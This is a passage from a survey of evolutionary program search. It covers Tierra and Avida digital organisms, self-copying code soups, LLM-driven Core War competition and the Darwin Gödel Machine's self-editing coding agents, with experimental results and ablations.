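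A light filter helped here. Simply taking the 15 best programs usually worked well, but sometimes too many of them were near-copies, and a filter threshold of 0.98 gave a better start. Stricter filters let in weaker programs and led to worse results.

Starting from a working program can also help the search. CUCo first produces a verified program and only then tries to make it faster. Varadharajan and colleagues report that without this step, the search wasted over 25% of its budget on programs that failed to compile or got stuck.

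### The choice of parents

ShinkaEvolve's parent rule spreads the search without comparing any programs. It multiplies two numbers for each program and picks parents in proportion to the product:

weight = σ(λ × (score − median score)) × 1 / (1 + number of offspring)

Here σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the median, and λ sets the selection pressure. With λ = 10, a program that scores 0.1 above the median and already has four offspring gets a weight of 0.73 / 5, or about 0.15. A program at the median with no offspring gets 0.5, so it is more than three times as likely to be the next parent.

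In Lange and colleagues' ablation, this rule beat always picking the best program, which improved quickly at first and then stalled. Always rewriting the original program did worst. Sakarvadia and colleagues' independent rewriting is nearly the same approach, but on circle packing it generally did better than their ordinary searches. How the budget is measured may explain part of the conflict. A request that includes many past programs uses more tokens, so a fixed token budget allows more attempts when each request contains only the original. The studies also used different language models. Among the 12 systems, the best combination of parent rule and request changed from task to task, so the evidence doesn't show that one parent rule is best.

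## What evolves when programs compete only with one another?

Programs that copy themselves evolve without a predefined score, whereas a search driven by a language model needs one. Without a score, it is hard to tell whether a population of programs is improving. A program may win only because its rivals are weak. Three variants can also beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the population keeps changing without getting better. To judge improvement, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on which rivals are present.

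### Tierra

Ray (1995), in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, describes Tierra, a simulated computer that he designed in 1989. He started each run with one handwritten program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, which could do nothing except copy itself:

1. It finds marker patterns at its own beginning and end, and subtracts the two positions to get its length.
2. It reserves an empty block of memory of that length.
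3. It calls its copy procedure, which writes the program into the block one instruction at a time.
4. It splits off the block. The offspring gets a simulated processor of its own, and the parent goes back to step 2.

The memory held about 60,000 instructions. By the time the system had executed some 400,000, about 375 programs and their unfinished copies filled the memory.

A circular queue gave each program a short turn on the real processor. New programs joined the bottom of a second queue, and when memory was full the system deleted the program at the top. A program that caused an error, for instance by searching for a marker that didn't exist, moved up a place, so faulty programs tended to die early. Otherwise the risk of death rose with age. Ray also made the system flip a random bit about once every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

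Tierra had no tasks or scores. When every program got equally long turns to run, a program could leave more copies only by spending fewer steps on each copy, or by avoiding errors and living a little longer. Code that did neither wasted time. Short programs had an advantage because they had fewer instructions to copy. Ray could remove this advantage by making each program's turn proportional to its length.

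He tried four sets of instructions. The table compares handwritten ancestors with evolved programs from two of them, in runs that favoured small size.

| Program | Instructions | Steps per copy | Steps per instruction copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor, original set | 80 | 839 | 10.5 |
| Evolved from it | 22 | 146 | 6.6 |
| Ancestor, fourth set | 82 | 688 | 8.4 |
| Evolved from it, one run | 24 | 95 | 4.0 |
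| Evolved from it, another run | 43 | 143 | 3.3 |

The 22-instruction program copied itself 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor, mostly because it was short. If turns had been proportional to program length, it would still have copied itself faster, but only by a factor of about 1.6.

The 43-instruction program improved in a different way. The ancestor's loop checked whether it had finished after copying each instruction, while the evolved loop copied three instructions per check, a technique called loop unrolling. Ray sees these more intricate programs as evidence that selection can build complexity. But the 43-instruction program still took 143 steps to copy itself, compared with 95 for the 24-instruction program, so with equal turns the shorter one would make three copies for every two the longer one made.

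Runs with identical settings often stopped improving at different program lengths. Programs improved fastest when mutations affected about one in four individuals per generation, and populations often died out when mutations affected half or more.

### Parasites

A program could also save steps by leaving out code that its neighbours had. Tierra prevented programs from writing into one another's memory but let them read and run one another's code.

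In the ancestor, the marker 1100 stood at the start of the copy procedure and 1110 at the end of the program. One flipped bit could turn the first marker into the second. A program with this mutation found the wrong marker when it measured itself and copied only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring had no copy procedure. When the offspring called one, the system searched nearby memory for 1100 and found it in a neighbour. The offspring then used its own processor to run the neighbour's procedure and copy itself.

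Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They took no processor time from their hosts, but their offspring took up memory. When hosts became scarce, the parasites' calls failed, the errors moved the parasites up the deletion queue, and the hosts recovered. With mutation switched off, the numbers of hosts and parasites rose and fell in cycles.

Some 79-instruction hosts were resistant to parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, the parasite left a few offspring before its lineage died out. Resistant hosts dominated some runs for long periods, which occasionally ended when a 51-instruction parasite overcame their resistance. Ray tested 14 other 51-instruction parasites against one of these hosts, and all of them failed.

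Another variant, 80 instructions long, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran the variant's copy procedure, the procedure kept control of the parasite's processor and replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the variant's. From then on, that processor made copies of the variant. These variants drove the parasites extinct. They were followed by 61-instruction programs that could copy themselves only next to others like them. Eventually 27-instruction programs spread by sitting between these neighbours and capturing their processors.

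Parasites also preserved variety. Ray started a population with hosts of 20 different lengths and no mutation, and only the eight shortest remained after 30 million instructions. When he added one type of parasite, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's. But parasites tended to die out once the programs had become very compact.

### Losing unused code

In *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution*, Ofria, Adami and Collier tested what happens to abilities that don't help a program copy itself. They took digital organisms that had evolved in Avida with rewards for computation and moved them to an environment where each organism got the same processor time whatever it did. Over 100 runs, the average program became shorter and took less time to copy itself, because the populations lost code that had been useful only in the old environment. Ofria and colleagues call this pressure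 toward shorter programs *compression selection*.

Selection can favor even small deletions. If copying time is proportional to length, removing one useless instruction from a program of 100 saves 1% of that time. In a population of 3,600, the size Ofria and colleagues used, that advantage is far above the 1/N limit. Unlike the logic operations in Nelson and Sanford's experiment, a deletion adds no code that later errors could destroy.

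Ofria and colleagues compare the result to an experiment that Spiegelman's group published in 1967. The group repeatedly transferred a virus's RNA to fresh test tubes containing the enzyme that copies it. The RNA no longer needed the parts that a virus uses to infect a cell, and molecules that had lost them were copied sooner. According to Ofria and colleagues, the RNA became about seven times shorter. The descendants of Tierra's ancestor became at most 3.6 times shorter, but both figures mainly reflect how much of the original RNA or program was unnecessary for copying.

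### Self-copiers from random code

Ray wrote his ancestor by hand. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, investigated whether self-copying programs could arise without one. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In their main language, only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, some of which change a byte or copy it to another place. Each round, called an epoch, had three steps:

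1. The system paired the programs at random and joined each pair end to end.
2. It ran the joined code until the code stopped or reached a step limit. The code could overwrite any part of the pair.
3. It cut the result in half and returned both halves to the soup.

The number of programs never changed, so a program that wrote itself over its partner gained a copy and the partner disappeared. The system applied no other selection.

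When one lineage takes over, the soup fills with similar programs, so a file compressor can shrink it far more than it could shrink random bytes. By this test, self-copiers took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within about 16,000 epochs. To find out where the self-copiers came from, the researchers ran each of several variations 1,000 times.

| Starting soup | Epochs | Runs taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs | 128 | 0.3% |
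| Random programs plus one handwritten self-copier | 128 | 22% |
| Random programs | about 16,000 | 40% |
| Random programs, no mutation, fixed pattern of pairings | about 16,000 | about 50% |

The short runs show that few soups contained a successful self-copier from the start. Even a handwritten self-copier took over only 22% of the time, so some vanish before they spread. If the same odds apply to self-copiers that arise at random, the 0.3% implies that about 14 soups in 1,000 had one early on, far short of 400. Takeovers also happened with mutation switched off. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

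A follow-up from the same Google team revises this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a test in *BFF* that can recognise a single self-copier before it spreads. The test runs a program with random partners for five generations and checks whether its copies still match. The researchers then counted the average number of programs they had to examine to find the first self-copier.

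| Source of the programs | Programs examined |
|---|---|
| Soup in which programs rewrite one another | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 grouped with the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps by making it easier for a program to read from its own start and write to its partner's start. Random sampling beat the soup only when Knierim and colleagues chose a suitable mix of bytes, and the two best mixes relied on knowing the language. The advantage remained when they changed only one byte in 200 at a time instead of replacing whole programs. The best mix then needed 1.9 million programs, compared with 950 million when all byte values were equally likely.

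Random mutation alters each program separately, so it can produce a self-copier but can't spread one through the soup. Spreading requires programs to overwrite one another. When Knierim and colleagues blocked many of the steps by which programs combine copied pieces into longer ones, self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over. A search without competition can find a self-copier just as fast, so the appearance of the first one is poor evidence that competition increases ability.

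Once self-copiers existed, competition shaped them, but not always towards shorter code. In one version of the experiment, which used a different language, processors started at random points in a single long memory. The successful programs had a long idle stretch followed by a short copying loop. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the idle code acted as a buffer, since a processor that started partway through the loop would usually hit an error. The buffer also reduced the number of copies a program could make, so its length was a compromise.

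The original result does not extend to every language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction, the researchers saw no self-copiers after billions of executions. The shortest one they could write by hand was 60 bytes. Self-copiers also failed to emerge in a modified version of SUBLEQ that allows a 25-byte one, although handwritten ones often took over the population when the researchers added them. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* that a system can be capable of any computation and still not support self-copying beyond trivial cases.

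### Hosts that have to keep changing

Tierra's parasites changed what made a good host, but Ray had no fixed scale for ranking the hosts' defences. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) used one in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*. Their hosts were Avida organisms that had to perform at least one of nine logic functions to get resources, and harder functions earned nothing extra. The team measured a function's difficulty by the minimum number of NAND operations it needs, from one for NOT to five for EQU, which checks whether two inputs agree. A parasite could infect a host if the two shared a function, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time.

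All populations started with hosts that could perform only NOT. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. The populations without parasites also became slightly more complex, because they had started with the simplest hosts that could survive, so their complexity could only increase.

Hosts escaped infection by switching to a function that the parasites didn't perform. Their first new function was usually NAND, which is as simple as NOT. But the parasites kept old functions while gaining new ones, and many ended up with four or five. Hosts that performed simple functions therefore remained vulnerable, while those that performed harder ones survived. Most hosts still performed only one function, since each additional one exposed them to more parasites. They became more capable only in that they performed a harder function.

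Several further experiments support this explanation:

- When Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts' functions became simpler, though they remained harder than in populations that had never had parasites.
- In another test, they repeatedly picked a single resistant host and then a single parasite that could infect it. Old types of parasite could not accumulate, and the hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites.
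- They also exposed hosts to a varied set of parasites that couldn't evolve. These hosts evolved harder functions than hosts without parasites, but easier ones than hosts whose parasites evolved with them.

In a fourth test, the researchers replayed the changes in parasites from an earlier run, so the parasites changed but did not respond to the new hosts. The hosts again fell short of those in the full experiment. This result is harder to interpret because the hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 of the replays, which may explain some of the difference.

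Mutations that swapped one function for another were also more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved alone. A host lineage that could switch functions with a single mutation was more likely to survive the next wave of parasites.

Even so, the researchers chose the nine functions and required a host to perform one of them to get resources. The parasites pushed hosts towards the harder of these functions, the hardest of which was EQU.

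### Language models in an arms race

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, applied the same idea to Core War, the game in which programs fight for control of a simulated memory. Their system is an evolutionary algorithm, but the score depends entirely on the opponents:

1. A run starts with one program, which in the main experiment was written by a human.
2. In each round, the language model edits programs, and a MAP-Elites grid keeps the best one for each combination of memory use and number of parallel processes started.
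3. The round's best program joins the list of opponents, and the next round searches for a program that does well against the whole list.

Programs earn points for every moment they survive, and they earn more when fewer rivals are left. If two programs battle for two points and one crashes halfway through, the crashed program gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5.

Kumar and colleagues first tested selection against fixed opponents. They ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written programs, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Of the human programs, 89.1% lost to at least one evolved program, and 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one. But on average, a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of them. Most evolved programs were specialists adapted to the one opponent they faced.

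The researchers then ran the full procedure from 96 different starting programs and tested each round's winner against 317 human-written programs. On average, winners from later rounds beat or tied a larger share of them. One winner beat 80%, but Kumar and colleagues picked it to show what the method could achieve, so it isn't typical. This test is the best evidence in these experiments that competition made programs better in general, because the human-written programs played no part in selecting the winners.

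Winners from different runs also became more alike in how they fared against each human-written opponent, while their code stayed just as different. The trend was weak, and the researchers could detect it only by combining many runs. Within a single run, changes slowed, partly because each new opponent made up a smaller share of the growing list.

Runs that faced up to ten earlier winners produced 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors triples, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, than runs that faced only the latest winner. The language model's search also benefited from a grid that filtered out redundant programs based on their behaviour. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell that kept only the best program, the search did significantly worse.

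Competition alone reliably made programs better at copying themselves. The gain was large in Tierra, but Ray remarks that organisms evolving freely do no useful work. Populations gained wider abilities in Avida and Core War, where opponents kept changing. Old opponents mattered in both, although the Core War programs became more general even when they faced only the latest winner. People had designed both contests so that harder functions or stronger play could be rewarded, and these experiments do not show that competition would improve such abilities without such a design.

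## Can rewarding a task make a population more capable?

A program that competes only to copy itself gains nothing from doing arithmetic. An experimenter can change that by giving programs more chances to reproduce when they solve a problem. The programs still copy themselves, as in Tierra, but their fitness now depends partly on a task the experimenter chose. Experiments from 2003 and 2026 show that this can make a population more capable, but that rewarding only the hardest task achieves very little.

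### How Avida pays for logic

According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993 at the California Institute of Technology. Its organisms get extra processor time for performing logic operations, which lets them copy themselves faster. Each organism also has its own memory, which its neighbours cannot read or run by default, so parasites like Tierra's cannot arise unless a researcher adds them.

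An Avida organism is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. Only one, nand, performs logic. It takes two 32-bit strings and writes a 0 wherever both have a 1, and a 1 everywhere else. An organism earns a reward when it reads strings and outputs the exact result of one of nine logic operations, and it earns each reward only once in its lifetime.

EQU, which marks the positions where two strings agree, is the hardest of the nine tasks and takes at least five nand steps. The table shows each step of one way to do it on four-bit strings.

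| Step | Result | Rewarded operation | Speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs A and B | 1100, 1010 | | |
| M = A nand B | 0111 | NAND | 2 |
| P = A nand M | 1011 | OR_N | 4 |
| Q = B nand M | 1101 | OR_N again | no further reward |
| X = P nand Q | 0110 | XOR | 16 |
| X nand X | 1001 | EQU | 32 |

Each intermediate result is the answer to a simpler operation, so an organism that can already compute XOR needs just one more nand step, with the right input and output instructions around it, to compute EQU. Outputting the answer to an operation that needs at least n nand steps multiplies an organism's speed by 2^n. These rewards multiply together, so an organism that outputs all four answers runs 4,096 times as fast as one that outputs none. Organisms also receive processor time in proportion to their length, which removes the advantage that short programs had in Tierra.

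### With and without simpler rewards

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used these rewards in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how a complex ability can arise through random mutation. Each population had 3,600 organisms and started from copies of one handwritten ancestor, which could reproduce but not perform any logic operation. Of its 50 instructions, 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Offspring had 0.225 mutations on average, and no single mutation could give the ancestor even the easiest operation. The runs lasted about 16,000 generations.

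| Rewarded operations | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tested 21.5 million genotypes on average, compared with 12.2 million in the populations with all nine rewards, because their programs were shorter and reproduced faster. With no successes in 50 runs, their true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, but it is clearly far below 46%.

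The middle row covers 36 sets of rewards. Lenski and colleagues left out the reward for each of the eight simpler operations in turn, then for each possible pair, and ran ten populations with each set. EQU evolved at least once under every set, so none of these rewards or pairs of rewards was necessary. The drop from 46% to 34% could be due to chance, and ten populations per set are too few to show which rewards helped most.

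Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler operations on which EQU could build. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, since it holds that complex features arise by modifying simpler ones that were already useful. That answers the biological objection, but the method still has a drawback for anyone who wants to breed capable programs, because a person had to supply a graded series of useful tasks. However, the 36 sets of rewards show that this person didn't need to know the exact route to EQU.

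### One lineage, step by step

Avida records every birth, so Lenski and colleagues could trace the ancestry of the most common program at the end of one run. It was 344 steps from the ancestor, where a step is a generation in which the offspring differed from its parent. EQU first appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful.

Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3%, and they probably spread because a useful mutation soon appeared in the same program. Two others reduced fitness by more than half. One disrupted copying, and the next mutation in the lineage repaired the damage. The other, at step 110, destroyed the ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms ever had this version of the program, and one of their offspring gained the ability to perform EQU.

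To find out whether this was a coincidence, the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first program that could perform EQU. The program could no longer perform EQU, so the mutation had been necessary. Counting rewards alone, step 110 halved the program's speed. Step 111 multiplied the speed by 32 because the program gained EQU, but divided it by 4 because the same mutation destroyed AND. After both steps, the program ran four times as fast as its grandparent.

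A single mutation completed EQU, but EQU also depended on code that had accumulated over many earlier steps. The researchers disabled each of the program's 60 instructions in turn and found that 35 were necessary for EQU. Of these, 22 were also necessary for simpler operations. The ancestor had supplied eight of the 35, and 26 of the other 27 had evolved before any program in the lineage performed EQU.

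The other 22 successful populations took very different routes. EQU appeared after 51 to 721 steps, although 16 mutations would have been enough in principle. The parents of the first EQU performers could already do four to eight of the simpler operations, with a median of seven. In 20 of the 23 populations, the final mutation would have been harmful if EQU had earned no reward, usually because it destroyed a simpler operation.

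### Harmful steps that pay off later

Five of the 23 populations gained EQU immediately after a harmful mutation, and in three of them reversing that mutation removed EQU. A rule that immediately deleted every offspring with a lower score than its parent would have blocked those three routes.

Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, tested how much such steps matter over a long period. As mentioned earlier, populations adapted less well when the researchers prevented harmful mutations. The researchers also traced the ancestry of the most successful program in each normal population and undid each harmful mutation to see what would have happened without it.

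In an article about the work, Covert reports that 50 populations, each evolving for 45,000 generations, produced only 36 harmful mutations that later combined with another mutation to give a net benefit. Eleven of these were necessary for the population's continued evolution. The advantage of allowing harmful mutations shrank or disappeared when the researchers substantially raised or lowered the mutation rate. Beneficial combinations like these are rare, and a designer can't tell in advance which harmful variants are worth keeping. These findings support weaker selection, or an archive that keeps some lower-scoring programs, but not keeping every failure.

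### A soup that has to do arithmetic

Lenski and colleagues started from a handwritten program that could already copy itself. In July 2026, researchers at Google described an experiment in which both copying and problem-solving had to evolve from random bytes. It extended the company's 2024 "soup" experiment, in which random programs are joined in pairs and run, and one can overwrite the other.

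The population contained 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each, written in the instructions of the Z80, an eight-bit processor from the 1970s. They sat on a grid that the researchers divided into 32 niches of 16,384 programs, giving each niche its own polynomial to compute. Eighteen of the polynomials were linear (such as 2n), ten were quadratic and four were cubic. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so a program has to compute even n² by repeated addition. Answers wrap around at 256.

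In each of a million rounds, or epochs, the system did the following:

1. It changed a random byte in about one program in 64.
2. It paired programs, usually with a neighbour on the grid.
3. It ran the first program of each pair alone on three random inputs from 0 to 15 and compared its answers with the niche's polynomial.
4. If all three answers were right, it ran the joined pair with a probability close to 1. Otherwise it did so with a probability of 0.3.
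5. After a joint run, it cut the result in half and put both halves back on the grid.

Solving the task gave a program up to 3.3 times as many chances to write itself over a partner, but did not protect it from being overwritten on a neighbour's turn. The researchers counted a task as solved when at least 10% of the programs in its niche gave the right answer for all 16 inputs.

Here the system applies the tests from outside the population. *Prebiotic Functional Programs* (2025) describes a way to put the tests inside the population, a soup of small mathematical functions that combine in pairs. The researchers add functions that test the others and output copies of those that pass.

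### From bulky to compact copying

A 32-byte program has to hold both its copying code and its arithmetic. One kind of self-copier filled all 32 bytes with a repeated pair of bytes that load a value and push it onto the stack, a region of memory for temporary storage. The stack started at the end of the partner's half and grew backwards, so each push wrote part of the program into the partner. This worked for copying but left no room for a task.

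Another kind used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. With LDIR, a self-copier needs only four bytes, which leaves 28 for arithmetic. Compact copiers replaced the bulky ones, and the pressure to solve tasks sped up this change. It did so even though programs had fewer chances to interact, since those that failed a task ran only 30% of the time, while the comparison populations without tasks ran every pair they formed. The number of tasks solved fell and then recovered. A likely reason is that a spreading self-copier also overwrites its neighbours' task code, which can only return once the copying code leaves enough room for it.

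Compact copying code also withstands mutation better. In a 32-byte program, a random change to one byte misses a four-byte copier seven times out of eight, but always hits a copier that fills the whole program. Even if every hit stopped a program from copying itself, about a third of the programs with four-byte copiers would still copy themselves after eight mutations.

The researchers also disabled LDIR and its close relatives except LDD, which copies one byte at a time. A program then had to build its own loop around LDD, which took 11 bytes in the version they tested. The change to compact copying was much slower, so they ran these simulations ten times as long.

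*Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (2015), an earlier Avida study, suggests a related trade-off. It divides self-copiers that arose from random code into two classes, one better at improving its own copying and the other better at acquiring new functions. Which self-copier takes over first can therefore affect which functions the population can acquire later.

### A price on running time

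A program that passed the test in the Google soup lost some of its reward for every step it took:

chance of interacting = 1 − C × k / 512

Here k is the average number of steps over the three test runs, 512 is the step limit, and C sets the size of the penalty. With the usual C = 0.3, a program that takes 55 steps interacts 97% of the time, and one that never stops interacts 70% of the time. With C = 0.7, a correct program that never stops has no advantage over one that fails.

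The researchers ran 100 simulations at each of eight penalty values between 0 and 0.7. Higher penalties did not change how often solutions emerged, but they made the solutions run faster. The programs evolved to stop as soon as they had an answer.

In a minority of runs, programs evolved to behave differently during the test than when they interacted with each other. The system passed the test input in a particular register, a small storage slot in the processor, which always held zero when two programs interacted. These programs checked the register and stopped early only if it was not zero. This became more common as the penalty rose, though the correlation was weak.

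Other programs skipped their copying code during the test, when a copy had no lasting effect but still took 32 to 46 steps. At the usual penalty, skipping it raises a program's chance of interacting by two to three percentage points. One program that computes n² did this by having the processor read the same bytes in two ways. Z80 instructions vary in length, so the meaning of a byte depends on where the processor starts reading. During a test, the processor read the two bytes of LDIR, the copy instruction, as an address. During an interaction, a jump made it start at a different byte, so it read them as LDIR and copied the program. The program took about 26 steps on average in the test, while a program that computed the easier 2n but always copied itself took 55.

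### Contact between niches

The researchers varied how often the system paired a program with a random partner from the whole population instead of a neighbour. When this never happened, the niches solved nothing beyond linear polynomials. When it happened in 5% of pairings, populations solved significantly more tasks than at either 0% or 50%. The 50% rate probably did worse because nearly half of a program's partners would come from niches with other tasks, so outsiders would keep overwriting local solutions before these could spread.

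The 5% rate also beat concentrating on one task at a time. In a control experiment, the researchers gave a single task to the whole population of 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as each niche had. Across all the tasks, this approach solved at most 15, all among the simplest.

They then tried giving partial credit, so that a program's chance of interacting rose as its answers got closer to the right ones. This made no significant difference, with or without separate niches. A program can give a close answer without having nearly correct code. For the input 7, the right answer for n³ is 343, which wraps around to 87. A program that computes n² needs only one more multiplication but answers 49, while a program that always answers 90 is much closer. Rewarding programs for solving n² would give the first program credit for its progress.

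The populations that Lenski and colleagues rewarded only for EQU failed for a similar reason, since selection did not preserve the simpler operations. The two experiments keep intermediate solutions in different ways. An Avida organism can grow longer and keep several operations, and the lineage the team traced ended with 83 instructions and all nine operations. In the Google soup, a program has a fixed 32 bytes and its niche rewards one task, so intermediate solutions survive in other niches and reach new tasks by migration.

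Biological models also suggest that dividing a population can help, even if every group faces the same conditions. When a small group drifts through a harmful stage to a better one, migrants can spread the improvement. *Impact of complex spatial population structure on early and long-term adaptation* (2024) reports that, when mutation and migration are rare, certain uneven patterns of migration weaken selection and let populations reach higher fitness peaks first in most of the landscapes it examines. But the main benefit in the Google soup came from having different tasks in different places. The single-task population failed even though it also lived on a grid where programs mostly met neighbours.

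### Which stepping stones?

The researchers traced where solutions came from by labelling each program with the last solved niche to contribute material to its lineage. Solutions to harder polynomials tended to descend from particular easier niches. The labels don't identify where the useful code originated, because a lineage can pass through a niche without keeping anything important from it.

The researchers therefore tested the routes. They gave the entire population one task at a time and moved to the next once a program had completely solved the current one. Programs that could still solve the previous task received a smaller reward for it. One sequence went from easy to hard, starting with n, n², n³. The other followed a common route in the labels, which was 2n, n² + n, 2n² + n, and then two longer cubic polynomials. Populations given the second sequence did much better on quadratic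 and cubic tasks.

The obvious order may have been worse because of how the programs computed the tasks. In a version of the experiment in which programs did not have to copy themselves, one program computed n² + n in eight bytes by adding n to itself in a loop that ran n + 1 times. Another computed n² in nine bytes by running the same loop and then subtracting n. For these programs n² + n is the simpler task, although a person would probably teach n² first. A designer who chooses the intermediate tasks by hand can easily put them in the wrong order. Many niches with different tasks avoid this problem because the population can find a workable order itself.

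Lenski and colleagues found that no particular operation was essential, while the Google result depended strongly on the sequence. But the experiments tested different things. Lenski and colleagues removed at most two of eight simpler rewards and let the population earn the rest in any order, whereas each Google sequence allowed only one route.

### Copying by the system

The Google researchers also ran a version in which the system copied programs exactly, so the programs needed no copying code. The table compares 2,000 runs of each version.

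| Tasks | Programs copy themselves | System copies them |
|---|---|---|
| 18 linear | Solved in most runs | Solved in most runs |
| 10 quadratic | About 50–60% of runs | Over 96% on average |
| 4 cubic | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

When the system copied the programs, they could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic, and copying never damaged their solutions. The version with built-in copying, which is close to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, is therefore the better choice for anyone who only wants solved tasks.

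Self-copying populations reached each task by more varied routes than populations with built-in copying, where the ancestors of a solution came from the same niche in most runs. The difference remained at every mutation rate the researchers tried, so more copying errors alone do not explain it. The extra variety did not help the populations solve tasks, though it might help on problems where the usual route is blocked, which the experiment did not test.

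### Small programs and simple tasks

Both experiments used tiny programs and a short list of closely related tasks. In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced, programs performed all nine operations from step 306 onward. After that, no operations were left to reward, and fitness could rise only through more efficient copying. The Google researchers acknowledge that their tasks were relatively simple and came from a single class. They also point to the 32-byte limit and the lack of any way for programs to cooperate on a solution.

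Adding harder tasks did produce somewhat more capable programs. When the researchers expanded the soup to 64 niches, with polynomials of up to the sixth degree, one population evolved a program that computed n⁶ + n² + n exactly. Computing each power separately would have needed more storage than a 32-byte program had. The program instead used the equivalent form n × (1 + n × (1 + n⁴)), which it could compute with a single running total.

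When the researchers changed one byte of this program by hand, it computed a fourteenth-degree polynomial. A single random mutation could have made the same change, but no niche rewarded that polynomial, so the mutant would have failed its test and lost its parent's advantage.

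## Can AI agents be improved by copying, altering and selecting them?

The programs that evolved to do arithmetic in Google's 2026 experiment were 32 bytes long. Since 2025, researchers have run the same cycle of copying, altering and testing on much larger programs called coding agents. A coding agent is a language model plus a *scaffold*, a program that passes the task to the model, runs the commands the model outputs and returns the results. The experiments below keep the model fixed and evolve the scaffold. Since the scaffold is code, an agent can edit a copy of its own, so the parent is the variation operator for its offspring. An outside procedure still chooses the parents and scores the offspring, which makes these systems evolutionary algorithms.

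### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. *Goedel Machines* sets out the theory. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that such proofs are impossible in practice, and their system (DGM) tests each rewrite instead. It starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each iteration on their main benchmark has six steps:

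1. **Choice of parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive, by chance but with the odds tilted towards high scores and few working offspring.
2. **Diagnosis.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. **Self-edit.** The parent makes this change in a copy of its own code.
4. **Check.** The new agent tries ten tasks. If its code doesn't run or it can no longer edit files, the system discards it.
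5. **Benchmark.** A working agent tries 50 more tasks. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two, it tries another 140.
6. **Archive.** Every working agent joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The rule for choosing parents has the same form as ShinkaEvolve's, except that the curve is centred on a score of 50% instead of the median. An agent that scores 50% and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.5 / 5 = 0.10. An agent that scores 30% and has no working offspring gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. The system uses this rule, rather than a redundancy filter, to spread the search across different agents.

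Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix reported problems in real Python projects, and in Polyglot it has to solve programming exercises in several languages. Hidden tests check the answers in both. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

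A human engineer might have tried many of the edits that helped. The evolved agents could view part of a file and replace a single passage. One rejected its own solution if it was empty or changed only test files, and tried again. Another made several attempts and had a model pick the best. OpenHands, an open-source agent built by people, solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The search therefore roughly matched existing human engineering, starting from an agent that Zhang and colleagues had deliberately kept simple.

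### What the ablations separate

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, search tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Initial agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

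The version in the third row keeps the archive, the parent rule and the tests, but offspring no longer edit themselves. It still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot, so ordinary variation and selection account for more than half of the improvement and self-editing for the rest. A comparison of new agents gives more direct evidence that evolved agents became better editors. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the initial agent made every edit.

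The last two rows concern the archive. A search that always built on its latest agent barely improved, because one bad edit made every later one harder. Always choosing the best agent did better, but still fell 8 to 10 points short of the full system. Two ancestors of the final SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents but led to better agents, as the harmful mutations in Avida led to fitter organisms.

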